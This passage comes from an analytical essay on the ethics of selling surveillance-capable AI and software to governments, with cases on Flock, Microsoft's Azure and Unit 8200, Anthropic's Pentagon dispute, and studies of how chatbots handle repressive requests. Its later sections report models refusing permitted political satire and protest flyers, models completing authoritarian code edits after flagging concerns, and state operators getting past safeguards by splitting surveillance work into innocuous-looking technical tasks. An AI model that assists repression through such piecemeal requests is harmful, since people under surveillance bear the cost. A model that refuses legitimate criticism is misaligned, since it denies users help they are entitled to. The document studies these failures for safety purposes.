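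The reseller gives the vendor the best legal protection and the least information. The Colombian reseller of S2T's tools, described earlier, at least named its intended customer. This one lets the vendor avoid knowing who the customer is, which protects the vendor under a legal test based on knowledge. Courts can reduce that protection by inferring that the seller must have known about widely reported abuses, as the Ninth Circuit did. But they can't impute knowledge of the Egyptian police's abuses to a vendor that never learned its software was going to Egypt. The sensible course is to refuse the sale until the reseller names the end users and lets the vendor approve them.

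The knowledge standard also discourages vendors from recording their estimates of risk. A vendor that writes down a 30 per cent risk of torture and then sells has produced evidence against itself, while a competitor that never made an estimate can plead ignorance. Some companies' lawyers will therefore advise against written forecasts. The Dual-Use Regulation handles this better because it obliges exporters to check for risks and lets them take their doubts to the licensing authority.

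### Arguments about refusing

Even when a sale is legal, the vendor may refuse it. Salespeople often object that another vendor will supply the product anyway. For plain text sorting they are largely right, because general-purpose models already do it so cheaply. But a refusal can still delay the customer or leave it with something worse. Suppose the ministry wants a five-year contract, and the vendor thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a rival would have an equivalent system running after one year, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody would. On average, refusing prevents this many years of use:

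0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 years

If a rival were certain to start next week, refusing to sell would prevent almost nothing, so the effect of refusing depends on how scarce the vendor's product is. In Cisco's case, China allegedly couldn't build such a system at the time, and the Ninth Circuit considered the company's help more significant for that reason. For the complaint detector, the scarce part is more likely to be the engineers who keep the whole product working, so a vendor could reasonably worry more about its maintenance contract than about its classifier.

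People who believe that some kinds of help are wrong in themselves will reject this calculation. They would say that a locksmith shouldn't open a door for a burglar even if another locksmith would do it. The law of complicity is closer to their view than to the salespeople's, because a helper can be liable if the help had a substantial effect, even if someone else would have given it.

A more serious objection is that refusing to sell denies people a useful service. People under a bad government also need clean water, and they may have no newspaper or opposition party to complain through. The Chinese migrant workers whose petition got them their wages would have been worse off if officials had never read it. If the ministry really would have mended pipes, the same two years count against refusing.

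The best answer is to offer a version of the service that is less useful for finding critics. The vendor could propose sending counts by district, without names, to the department that repairs pipes. If the ministry accepts, residents get most of the benefit. If it insists on names and can't explain why repairs require them, the vendor has learned that repairs weren't the ministry's main reason for wanting the service. This approach works less well when the ministry legitimately needs to reply to people.

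Some people object that elected governments, not companies, should decide what a firm may export, because citizens can vote out a government that allows bad exports but never chose the vendor's ethics committee. A company that refuses customers on political grounds could also refuse cities whose mayors it dislikes. Cisco made a legal version of this argument, saying it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which required licences to export police batons, whips and shields to China but not networking equipment.

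The Ninth Circuit answered that sellers of networking equipment weren't exempt from other laws just because officials hadn't regulated the equipment. The same reasoning applies in ethics, since a government that permits a sale doesn't require anyone to make it. Governments also have their own motives. Sherman writes that the Associated Press found that both Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged American technology companies as they helped build China's surveillance system, even while activists warned about its use against dissidents. The residents whom the ministry will monitor also can't vote in the vendor's country.

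The argument is much stronger when the buyer is democratic. If a city council has debated the detector in public, decided who may see the names and left residents free to challenge it, the vendor should have a very good reason for overruling the council. The vendor can guard against its own prejudices by publishing its grounds for refusal in advance and applying them to all cities, whatever their politics.

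People who favour refusing argue that a sale gives a repressive government capacity and legitimacy even if the vendor's share is small. The capacity comes as much from updates and training as from the software. Cisco's engineers allegedly kept improving the Golden Shield for years and taught security officers how to use it. The legitimacy comes from the vendor's name, because a ministry that buys from a respected European firm can tell its critics and its next supplier that its system meets European standards.

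The strongest argument against walking away is that a vendor loses all influence by leaving, while one that stays can watch how the ministry uses the product, press for limits and threaten to stop the updates. The Guiding Principles treat this as a real possibility, but the vendor should ask what it could actually force the ministry to do. It has the most leverage before it signs, while the ministry still wants something from it. If the ministry won't accept an audit then, it is unlikely to accept one three years later.

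## Limiting the product and checking how it is used

A vendor that decides to sell to the city can still choose what the city gets. Each of the limits below makes the detector harder to adapt for use against critics, but also less useful to the water department, because an officer looking for critics and a foreman looking for leaks need many of the same capabilities.

| Limit | What someone looking for critics would have to do | What the city loses |
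|---|---|---|
| Totals by district instead of a list of posts | Find the posts again and sort them | The foreman learns the district but not the street |
| No total for fewer than ten accounts | Wait for more complaints, or fake some | Problems on small streets stay hidden |
| No account identifiers | Work out from other sources who wrote each post | Staff can't reply to the writer |
| Posts deleted after two weeks | Build each resident's history from scratch | Nobody can look up an old complaint that the city ignored |
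| No links to police records | Match residents to those records separately | Staff have to phone the police about a genuine threat |
| Hosted access, where the vendor runs the software and the city logs in | Use a login that the vendor can see and close | The city depends on the vendor's servers and prices |

A minimum group size is easy to get wrong. Suppose 52 accounts in a district complain about water, each naming one of three streets. The city sees 40 for Mill Street and 11 for Station Road, while the system hides the figure for the last street because it is below ten. Anyone can work out the hidden figure:

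52 − 40 − 11 = 1

On a short street, that could identify the person who complained. The vendor can avoid this by showing only district totals, or by hiding a second street. The minimum should also count accounts rather than posts, or one angry resident who posts ten times will pass as a group. Even then, an officer could create nine fake accounts that complain about a street and wait for the total to appear. If it did, he would know that at least one other account had complained. This is plausible, because S2T's operators also created fake accounts.

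Removing names does little to protect authors if the vendor keeps the text, because anyone can paste a public post into a search box and find who wrote it. A short retention period therefore has to cover the posts themselves. It also limits profiling, which depends on an account's history. If a resident complains once a week, a two-week store holds about two of their posts instead of the 52 they write in a year.

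### The redesigned detector

With all six limits, the morning list becomes a weekly table of districts, repair topics and numbers of accounts. When the figure for water jumps in one district, the city publishes a notice asking residents there to report their addresses to 311, so people who want a repair identify themselves knowingly.

This is slower, and it doesn't work for residents who don't trust the city enough to call. If the vendor had the system reply to each complaint automatically, and those replies were public, the city's account would display a list of everyone who had complained.

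Several repressive uses remain. The mayor can send police to a district with many complaints, either to discourage a gathering or to ask shopkeepers who is organising it. He can also punish the district by cutting its services. His staff can search the public posts themselves, using the table to decide where and when to look. No district size solves this, because the police and the foreman both want to know where people are unhappy, and larger districts would make the table less useful to both.

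The vendor can at least stop the city from entering its own topics, such as "the mayor", by offering only a fixed list of topics like water, roads and street lights. The city would then have to ask the vendor for a new topic when residents start complaining about something unexpected, such as the smell from a new factory.

### What a contract can add

A contract can forbid some uses that the design can't prevent. The city could promise to use the totals only for repairs, not share them with the police, and tell the vendor if another agency demands them. The vendor could reserve the right to inspect the usage records and suspend an account.

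Such promises have little effect unless somebody discovers a breach and can respond. The vendor may find it in its logs, or the customer may find it by checking its own staff. Journalists may hear of it from insiders or obtain records, and a court can make both sides produce evidence.

### Flock Safety and the search logs

Flock Safety's cameras photograph every passing car and record its number plate, colour, make and model, with the time and place. Thousands of American police agencies use them, and many let other agencies search their data. In *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, Koebler (2025) wrote that Flock marketed the system mainly to small towns, for fighting crimes such as carjacking and finding missing people. He found that local police also ran searches for "immigration" and for other ICE investigations, although ICE had no formal contract with Flock.

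These searches can be traced because the software has a field where officers enter a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving "protest" as the only reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 of these searches. Officers in Tempe, Arizona, apparently looked for any red vehicle on the road around the time of a protest against the Trump administration. Three agencies searched dozens of times for activists from an animal-rights group.

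Some searches had a better explanation. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone was causing harm during protests. Border Patrol looked up a driver who had raised his middle finger at its vehicles, but who had also allegedly forced one of them to brake hard. He later faced a federal charge. The logs prove that police used the network to look into protests, but they are weaker evidence of repression because they don't show what officers did with most of the results.

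Flock responded to the immigration reports by writing that ICE had no direct access and that customers owned and controlled the data. *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026), from the ACLU, calls this misleading because ICE could get the data through Flock's customers. The ACLU is campaigning against Flock, but some of its examples rest on the company's own admissions. When the police chief of Loveland, Colorado, raised concerns about federal agents using his town's data, Flock told him the agents no longer had access, and its chief executive told the press that Flock had no federal contracts. The company later admitted to pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Homeland Security, and its chief executive said it had "clearly communicated poorly."

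In April 2026, the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system could map a vehicle's movements. Flock's security chief said it couldn't, and the council approved a contract. The next day the council learned otherwise and cancelled the contract. Flock then acknowledged that its software makes a "heat map" of where cameras have photographed a vehicle over a period of up to a month, but called the dispute "a minor nuance".

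Flock also says it has paused Border Patrol's access, though EFF found that federal agents could still get data from local officers who ran searches for them or lent them logins. Flock said it would make officers select a specific crime before searching. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the company added further auditing and accountability controls in August 2026.

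Making officers choose a crime from a menu may not help much, because they can pick a false one as easily as they can type a vague word. EFF found that officers gave reasons such as "investigation" or "query" for about 20 per cent of the searches, or some 2.4 million, which is far too many to check by hand. Random checks would also miss most of the protest searches. If there were 600 of them among 12 million, an auditor who read 1,000 random entries would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Searching the log for "protest" would find careless officers at once, but not those who had learned to write something else. The ACLU of Oregon argues more broadly that logs are a poor check when they rely on officers to report their own reasons.

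Some careless entries still show how officers use the system. More than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime, Techdirt reports. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching plate databases for unauthorised purposes, frequently to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. In San Jose, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The police fired him, but he faced no criminal charge, partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches don't cover plate data.

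States have begun to set their own limits. In the autumn of 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to state a legitimate purpose for each search, audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them. Wyoming's lawmakers considered limiting how long police can keep records to three minutes. Deleting records that quickly would make it almost impossible to reconstruct who had attended a protest, but police who learned of a kidnapping an hour after it happened also couldn't search past records for the car.

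Local checks can miss searches made through a shared network. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that looks for unusual searches and a public transparency page. But DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that none of these cover outside agencies searching the town's cameras. This matters in practice because more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, according to Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026), and that help can include Flock data. Sania and colleagues, who examined six systems, including Flock, also find that fragmented systems can evade oversight by spreading responsibility. The vendor of the complaint detector can avoid this problem by never letting one city search another's data.

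### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold storage and AI services on Azure, its cloud computing platform, which have even more general uses than a complaint detector. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure for mass surveillance. The unit had stored millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* explains that the Israelis collected the calls with their own resources, put them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

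Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, helped by an independent technical consultancy. It said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes the evidence behind this decision as preliminary.

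Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes him as saying that this evidence included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can get such information from its own business records, which could show that a customer was storing a great deal of data but not whether the files held phone calls or satellite pictures. The journalists had sources who could tell them what was in the files. Microsoft's evidence therefore supports part of the story but doesn't independently establish what the unit did with the calls.

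Microsoft could act quickly once it was convinced, because the services ran on its computers. The shutdown came seven weeks after the report. But turning off an account doesn't stop a customer from collecting calls with its own equipment or storing them elsewhere. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes. The shutdown increased the unit's conversion work. It is strong evidence that a large vendor can enforce a limit against a government, though it does little to show that the surveillance ended.

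### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, disputed what a new contract would forbid. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

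In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it.

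The department answered that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over them. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In practice, the two positions differ mainly over surveillance that is lawful but that an analyst could never have done by hand. Sorting millions of public posts by whether they criticise the government may be an example, so a "lawful uses" clause would be a weak limit on a complaint detector.

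Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was labeling it a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company.

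The same day, OpenAI announced a deal with the department. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence of what the terms achieve, because he was writing about a rival just after losing the department as a customer. But in January, Hegseth had instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. If OpenAI's contract follows that instruction, its protection against domestic surveillance depends on the law and on what the safety layer can block.

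Anthropic's ban would have been hard to enforce in any case. The judge, Rita Lin, found it undisputed that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A monitoring tool scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Even asking about use could create distrust. The department cited an Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

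The department feared Anthropic had too much control. An official's memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, a claim the government largely abandoned in court. The official also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. Commanders would have good reason to reject that arrangement, whatever they thought of the two bans.

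Courts applying two different laws have so far disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

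Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before. Even a final victory might not bring the department back as a customer. MeriTalk points out that Lin's ruling doesn't oblige the department to use Claude, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

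Anthropic kept its two limits and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A city can't punish a vendor on that scale, but a small vendor that sells to a national government may lose more than the one contract if it insists on a limit. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals court's ruling leaves other contractors uncertain too.

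### Who found the problems

| Problem | Who brought it to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration searches in Flock's network | A journalist | Search data |
| Protest searches in the same network | A rights group | Logs from public records requests |
| Federal access to Loveland's cameras | The customer raised it | The police chief asked, and Flock later had to correct its answer |
| Flock's heat map in Oshkosh | The customer | The city learned the truth the day after approving the contract |
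| Unit 8200's stored phone calls | Journalists | People with knowledge of the system, then Microsoft's review |
| The unsupported claim that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | A court | Evidence that the two sides filed |

The vendor wasn't the first to expose the problem in any of these cases. That partly reflects which cases become public, and providers of general-purpose models do catch some misuse themselves and ban the accounts. But Flock's failure is hard to excuse this way, because the searches ran on its own servers and an employee could have checked them for the word "protest" at any time during those ten months.

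Microsoft had a harder task, because heavy use of storage is normal for a large customer. Its records became useful once journalists told it what to look for. Anthropic would have depended on outsiders even more, because it couldn't see any of the department's use of Claude.

The complaint detector's vendor should log every login, table viewed and file exported, and assign someone outside the sales team to read the log. The log needn't contain anything about residents, so the vendor can keep it for years while deleting the posts after two weeks. The vendor can also require the city to publish the log with officials' names removed. Reporters could then notice if the police department had opened the water-complaint totals the night before a protest, even if the vendor ignored it.

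### Signals that should reopen the decision

The vendor and the city should agree before the sale on which events will trigger a new review. The clearest trigger is a new agency gaining access, even informally, as when local officers lend their logins to federal agents. The vendor should therefore check for accounts that log in from several places, as well as for formal access requests.

**A new data link** can change how a product is used without adding any users. Plate readers compare each passing car with "hotlists" of vehicles police want to find. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, describes how such a list can let local cameras be used for immigration enforcement. In the city, the equivalent would be a request to map the complaint totals together with police patrols.

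Vague reasons for exports matter most when they become common. The vendor could require a repair ticket number for every export and begin a review if more than one export in twenty lacks a valid number. It should also check a sample of the tickets, since staff can invent ticket numbers as easily as reasons.

**A change of law** can loosen a contract's limits even if the wording stays the same. If a contract permits "any lawful use", each new police power expands what the customer may do with the product. A new rule can also take away the supplier's remedy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying AI models that American forces depend on unless the government approved. A supplier that had relied on being able to switch its model off would have had to reconsider that plan.

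A request to remove one of the agreed limits should also trigger a review, even when the customer gives a sensible reason. For example, a health department might want access to the water totals during a disease outbreak, and refusing would be foolish. During the review, the vendor should be able to block the new login or data link without shutting down the rest of the system, so that the water department can keep working.

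## Screening requests made to general-purpose AI models

The vendor of the complaint detector has met with the mayor's office, read the specification and signed a contract, so it has had a chance to ask who will receive the names. A company that offers a general-purpose model to millions of people has no such meeting with each user, and often knows little more about them than an email address and what they type.

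If a police officer pastes 200 posts into a chatbot and asks which ones criticise the mayor, the provider receives both the posts and the question, and the model can refuse. But many requests reveal far less. An engineer might paste in fifteen lines of code and ask the model to speed up a database search. The code could be the same whether the search looks for broken street lights or for residents who complain too often. The provider sees only this fragment of the project, and nothing in it indicates who will read the results.

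The model usually makes the first decision about a request, and has a few seconds to judge what the work is for. Providers can also use separate software to screen requests and employ investigators to look into suspicious accounts.

### Plain requests and routine code edits

In March 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested how models respond to requests for help in gaining undue power over other people. His 138 scenarios draw on the methods of past authoritarian governments. They include both building a mass surveillance system and using customers' data to find a company's critics, so the results cover more than state repression.

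Hall tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from asking outright for the harmful thing to asking for a routine edit to a program whose code had an openly authoritarian purpose. Other AI models graded each answer out of five, in rotation so that no model judged its own work. A score of four or more counted as resistance, meaning the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

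Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half. DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 per cent, including a request for a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would reward citizens for sharing government content and punish them for joining unauthorised protests. But all five models complied with the routine edits almost every time.

GPT-5.4, for example, refused to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organisers by face recognition. But it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. It also added a request limit to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. That system is close to what a corrupt mayor would want from the complaint detector.

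Hall concludes that models can't currently evaluate the systems they contribute to. But in some of his own examples, Claude had evidently recognised the code's purpose. It once warned of "a significant concern" about the code and then did the work anyway, and once refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. So some of the compliance may come from models that don't recognise what a program does, and some from models that do but treat a small edit as harmless.

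A provider would need different remedies for these two failures. It could train a model to read the surrounding code before changing it. But if the model already understands the code, the provider has to decide how much help is too much. Bug fixes are a hard case because the person asking may be a junior engineer who inherited the program and doesn't know what it is for. A warning could be valuable to that engineer, but it would do little to deter the official who commissioned the system. Hall's scoring counts a warning followed by finished work as compliance, which makes sense if the user is the official.

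The test has other limits. Hall planned to check a sample of the AI judges' grades against human ratings but hadn't yet done so when he published. He tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before a user's request. He also notes that a test of the public model can't measure what the head of an AI company, or an official with special access, could get a different version to do.

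### Whether models should refuse

Hall also sets out the case for and against teaching models to resist. As models do more of people's work, those without the right values could become tools for anyone who wants to repress others. The case against is that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe ordinary public administration or part of a system of repression, and the model can't distinguish the two. If it refused everything that someone might misuse, it would be useless to most government offices. Private companies would also be deciding which instructions an elected government may carry out.

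Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He would make models able to recognize what they are building, and let laws, contracts and democratic decisions determine when they should act on it. This is a sensible long-term plan, but a model that receives an ambiguous request today still has to respond. Often the best response will be to ask who will use the results. Users can lie about this, but asking delays honest users by only a minute.

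Anthropic has adopted Hall's test, starting with Claude Opus 4.8, and calls it "Undermining liberal democracy". According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, the company uses the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Opus 4.8 continued earlier models' improvement on the test, and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model appeared to do even better.

Training on the test may well make the models safer, but it also makes their scores harder to interpret. Hall had put his 138 scenarios and their results online for other researchers, and a model could learn to resist those scenarios but still help with a new one. Hall therefore wants more scenarios, kept secret so that no model has trained on them, and he wants other companies to adopt the test.

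A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so a provider needs to report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports both measures. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests and refused benign requests less often than almost any other recent model. These results cover harmful requests in general, so they don't show how Opus 5 would respond to a request to edit a database of dissidents.

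The same card reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better. If this also holds for the models in Hall's test, people who use a chatbot through its website may meet more resistance than he measured. A software company that connects its product directly to a model chooses its own system prompt, so it may meet no more resistance than he measured.

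### Plain requests for surveillance help

In one part of *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested ChatGPT by hand with 55 plain-language requests about surveillance, such as planning camera networks, locating individuals and writing code for face recognition. Between March and May 2026, the ordinary web version gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 per cent.

This seems to contradict Hall, who found that GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request. But Hall's plain requests had an easily recognised authoritarian aim, while Hussain's described surveillance tasks, some of which could be ordinary engineering. An airport, for example, might want a face-recognition system that works across several cameras. Other requests are harder to excuse. When asked for the specifications of a covert network of microphones in apartments, ChatGPT began to describe one. The studies also used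 different versions of the product and different scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

According to the study, any such percentage describes only the requests in the collection, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT helps with 60 per cent of all the surveillance requests it receives. Hussain designed the collection to show what kinds of help the chatbot could give, and revised it after testing early versions on ChatGPT.

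Hussain cites another test, SocialHarmBench, which has 585 requests about social and political harms in 34 countries. It leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent, so every request in it deserves a refusal and the results are easier to interpret. But this also excludes cases like the complaint detector, which are the hardest for a model to judge.

ChatGPT's helpful answers rarely suggested an alternative that would protect people's privacy. This seems like a missed opportunity because a model can suggest one without judging the user's motives. If an engineer asks for code to produce a daily list of residents who complain about the water, the model could write it and add that the repair crew might need only a total for each district. A repressive customer would ignore this advice, but an engineer who had included the names out of habit might take it.

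### What operators asked for in practice

The gap between openly repressive requests and technical work also appears in real cases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units, which it connected with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Both fed information into a shared system called Arman, where a person's file included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab labelled "action".

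Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop many of their requests for surveillance software. One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman. The other built a browser extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

Some requests for political sorting also passed screening. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and obtained the names of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, though a scholar of Iranian politics might run much the same analysis. The work on Arman contained better clues, because the unit gave Claude the system's source code, which may well have included the fields for beliefs and criminal records. A model that checked the code's purpose would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

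The safeguards had a similar weakness with another Iranian actor, who was building malicious software for use on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when individual tasks revealed less about the overall project.

A provider can't undo some uses of its model, as a case in Mali shows. A Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, used the model to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can identify speakers by voice, flag people who use encryption and produce a dossier on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted journalists and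 members of the opposition.

Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it ran local models on local computers. Claude had only helped to design and write it, so Anthropic had nothing to switch off, unlike Microsoft in the case of Unit 8200. The ban stopped the consultant from getting more help from Claude, at least through that account, and might slow repairs and new features.

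Catching such a project early therefore matters much more for a provider than for a vendor that hosts its own product. At least one request in the Malian case should have stood out. The operator asked to remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers, although Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records are disclosed. This may have been a small change to a default setting in the code, but an engineer who knew what the setting did would have wanted to know why the requirement was being removed.

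The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) are further removed from the surveillance itself. One involves the Chinese "social listening" tool mentioned earlier. In another, a user probably connected to a government entity asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The user didn't ask ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether any government body had used it.

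A proposal is ordinary office writing, but the purpose of this one, tracking people by ethnicity, was in its title. Other requests from accounts that OpenAI linked to the Chinese government were much harder to tell from innocent ones. One user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, another asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and a third asked for daily summaries of news on subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A journalist might ask for any of these. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the organisers' identities or the sources of funding.

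OpenAI presented these cases as a limited snapshot of individual users, not as evidence that Chinese institutions had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale. The wording of the last few requests would hardly justify a ban by itself, so a provider also has to know something about the account.

### When a model refuses the critics

If a provider tries to solve the problem by making its model more cautious about protests, police and political opinions, the model could also refuse to help people who are trying to resist repression, because they write about the same subjects.

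AI models already refuse some requests from people who want to criticise governments. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, published a test of ten models from six companies, including Meta. According to Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Board asked the models for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and leaders in ten countries. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, don't have such laws or don't enforce them.

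The models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address to models hosted mainly in the United States, so a poem mocking Thailand's rulers was harder to get even for a user outside Thailand.

Suzor, a member of the Board, writes that nobody knows exactly why this happens. Possible causes include bias in the training data and interactions between safety measures, and he thinks carelessness could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The explanations the models generated don't help identify the cause. In some, the stated reason was a policy against criticising any world leader, but the same models readily produced criticism of the leaders of permissive countries.

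When the Board asked for opinions instead of poems and flyers, the models' refusal rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups of countries, but their answers did. The models were more likely to advise supporting the permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because protest there would be dangerous. That may be good advice for someone in Riyadh, but it is less useful to a Saudi exile planning a march in London.

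The Board studied requests from critics, so its results don't show that screening for repression caused these refusals, but they show that a provider can't judge its safeguards by how many requests its model refuses. The provider should test both harmful requests and legitimate political ones, and compare the results across countries. Otherwise, a change that stops police from using the model to list protesters might also block protesters who want help with a flyer, and the provider would count both refusals as successes.

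### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate screen would mostly flag innocent requests, because so few requests serve repression. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 serve repression. Its screen catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones:

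90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than 1 per cent of the flags are right, compared with one in seven for the complaint detector, because repressive requests are far rarer than complaints about officials were in that example. For half the flags to be right, the screen would have to wrongly flag about 111 times fewer harmless requests.

If the provider blocks every flagged request automatically, it turns away about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 harmful ones. If staff check the flags first, at five minutes each, the work will take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one person. Unless the provider makes everyone wait, it will have answered the harmful requests long before the checks are finished.

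Screening works better for subjects that few people ask about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company releases in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in risky dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Few people need help with the most dangerous steps in biology, so a provider can block them with little disruption to other users. It can't do the same with requests to sort posts, translate messages or design databases, because these are among the most ordinary uses of a language model.

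### Combinations of tasks and whole accounts

AI companies can reduce wrong flags by looking for several tasks that are more suspicious together than apart. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) urge AI companies to act against governments that use their models to pursue critics abroad. The three work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats to civil society, and based their proposals on the cases in Anthropic's September report.

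*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, a November 2026 summary by the anoni.net community, describes a proposal for detection. A screen should flag accounts that combine social media monitoring with finding people's locations, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political leanings. It shouldn't rely on words that are easy to associate with repression.

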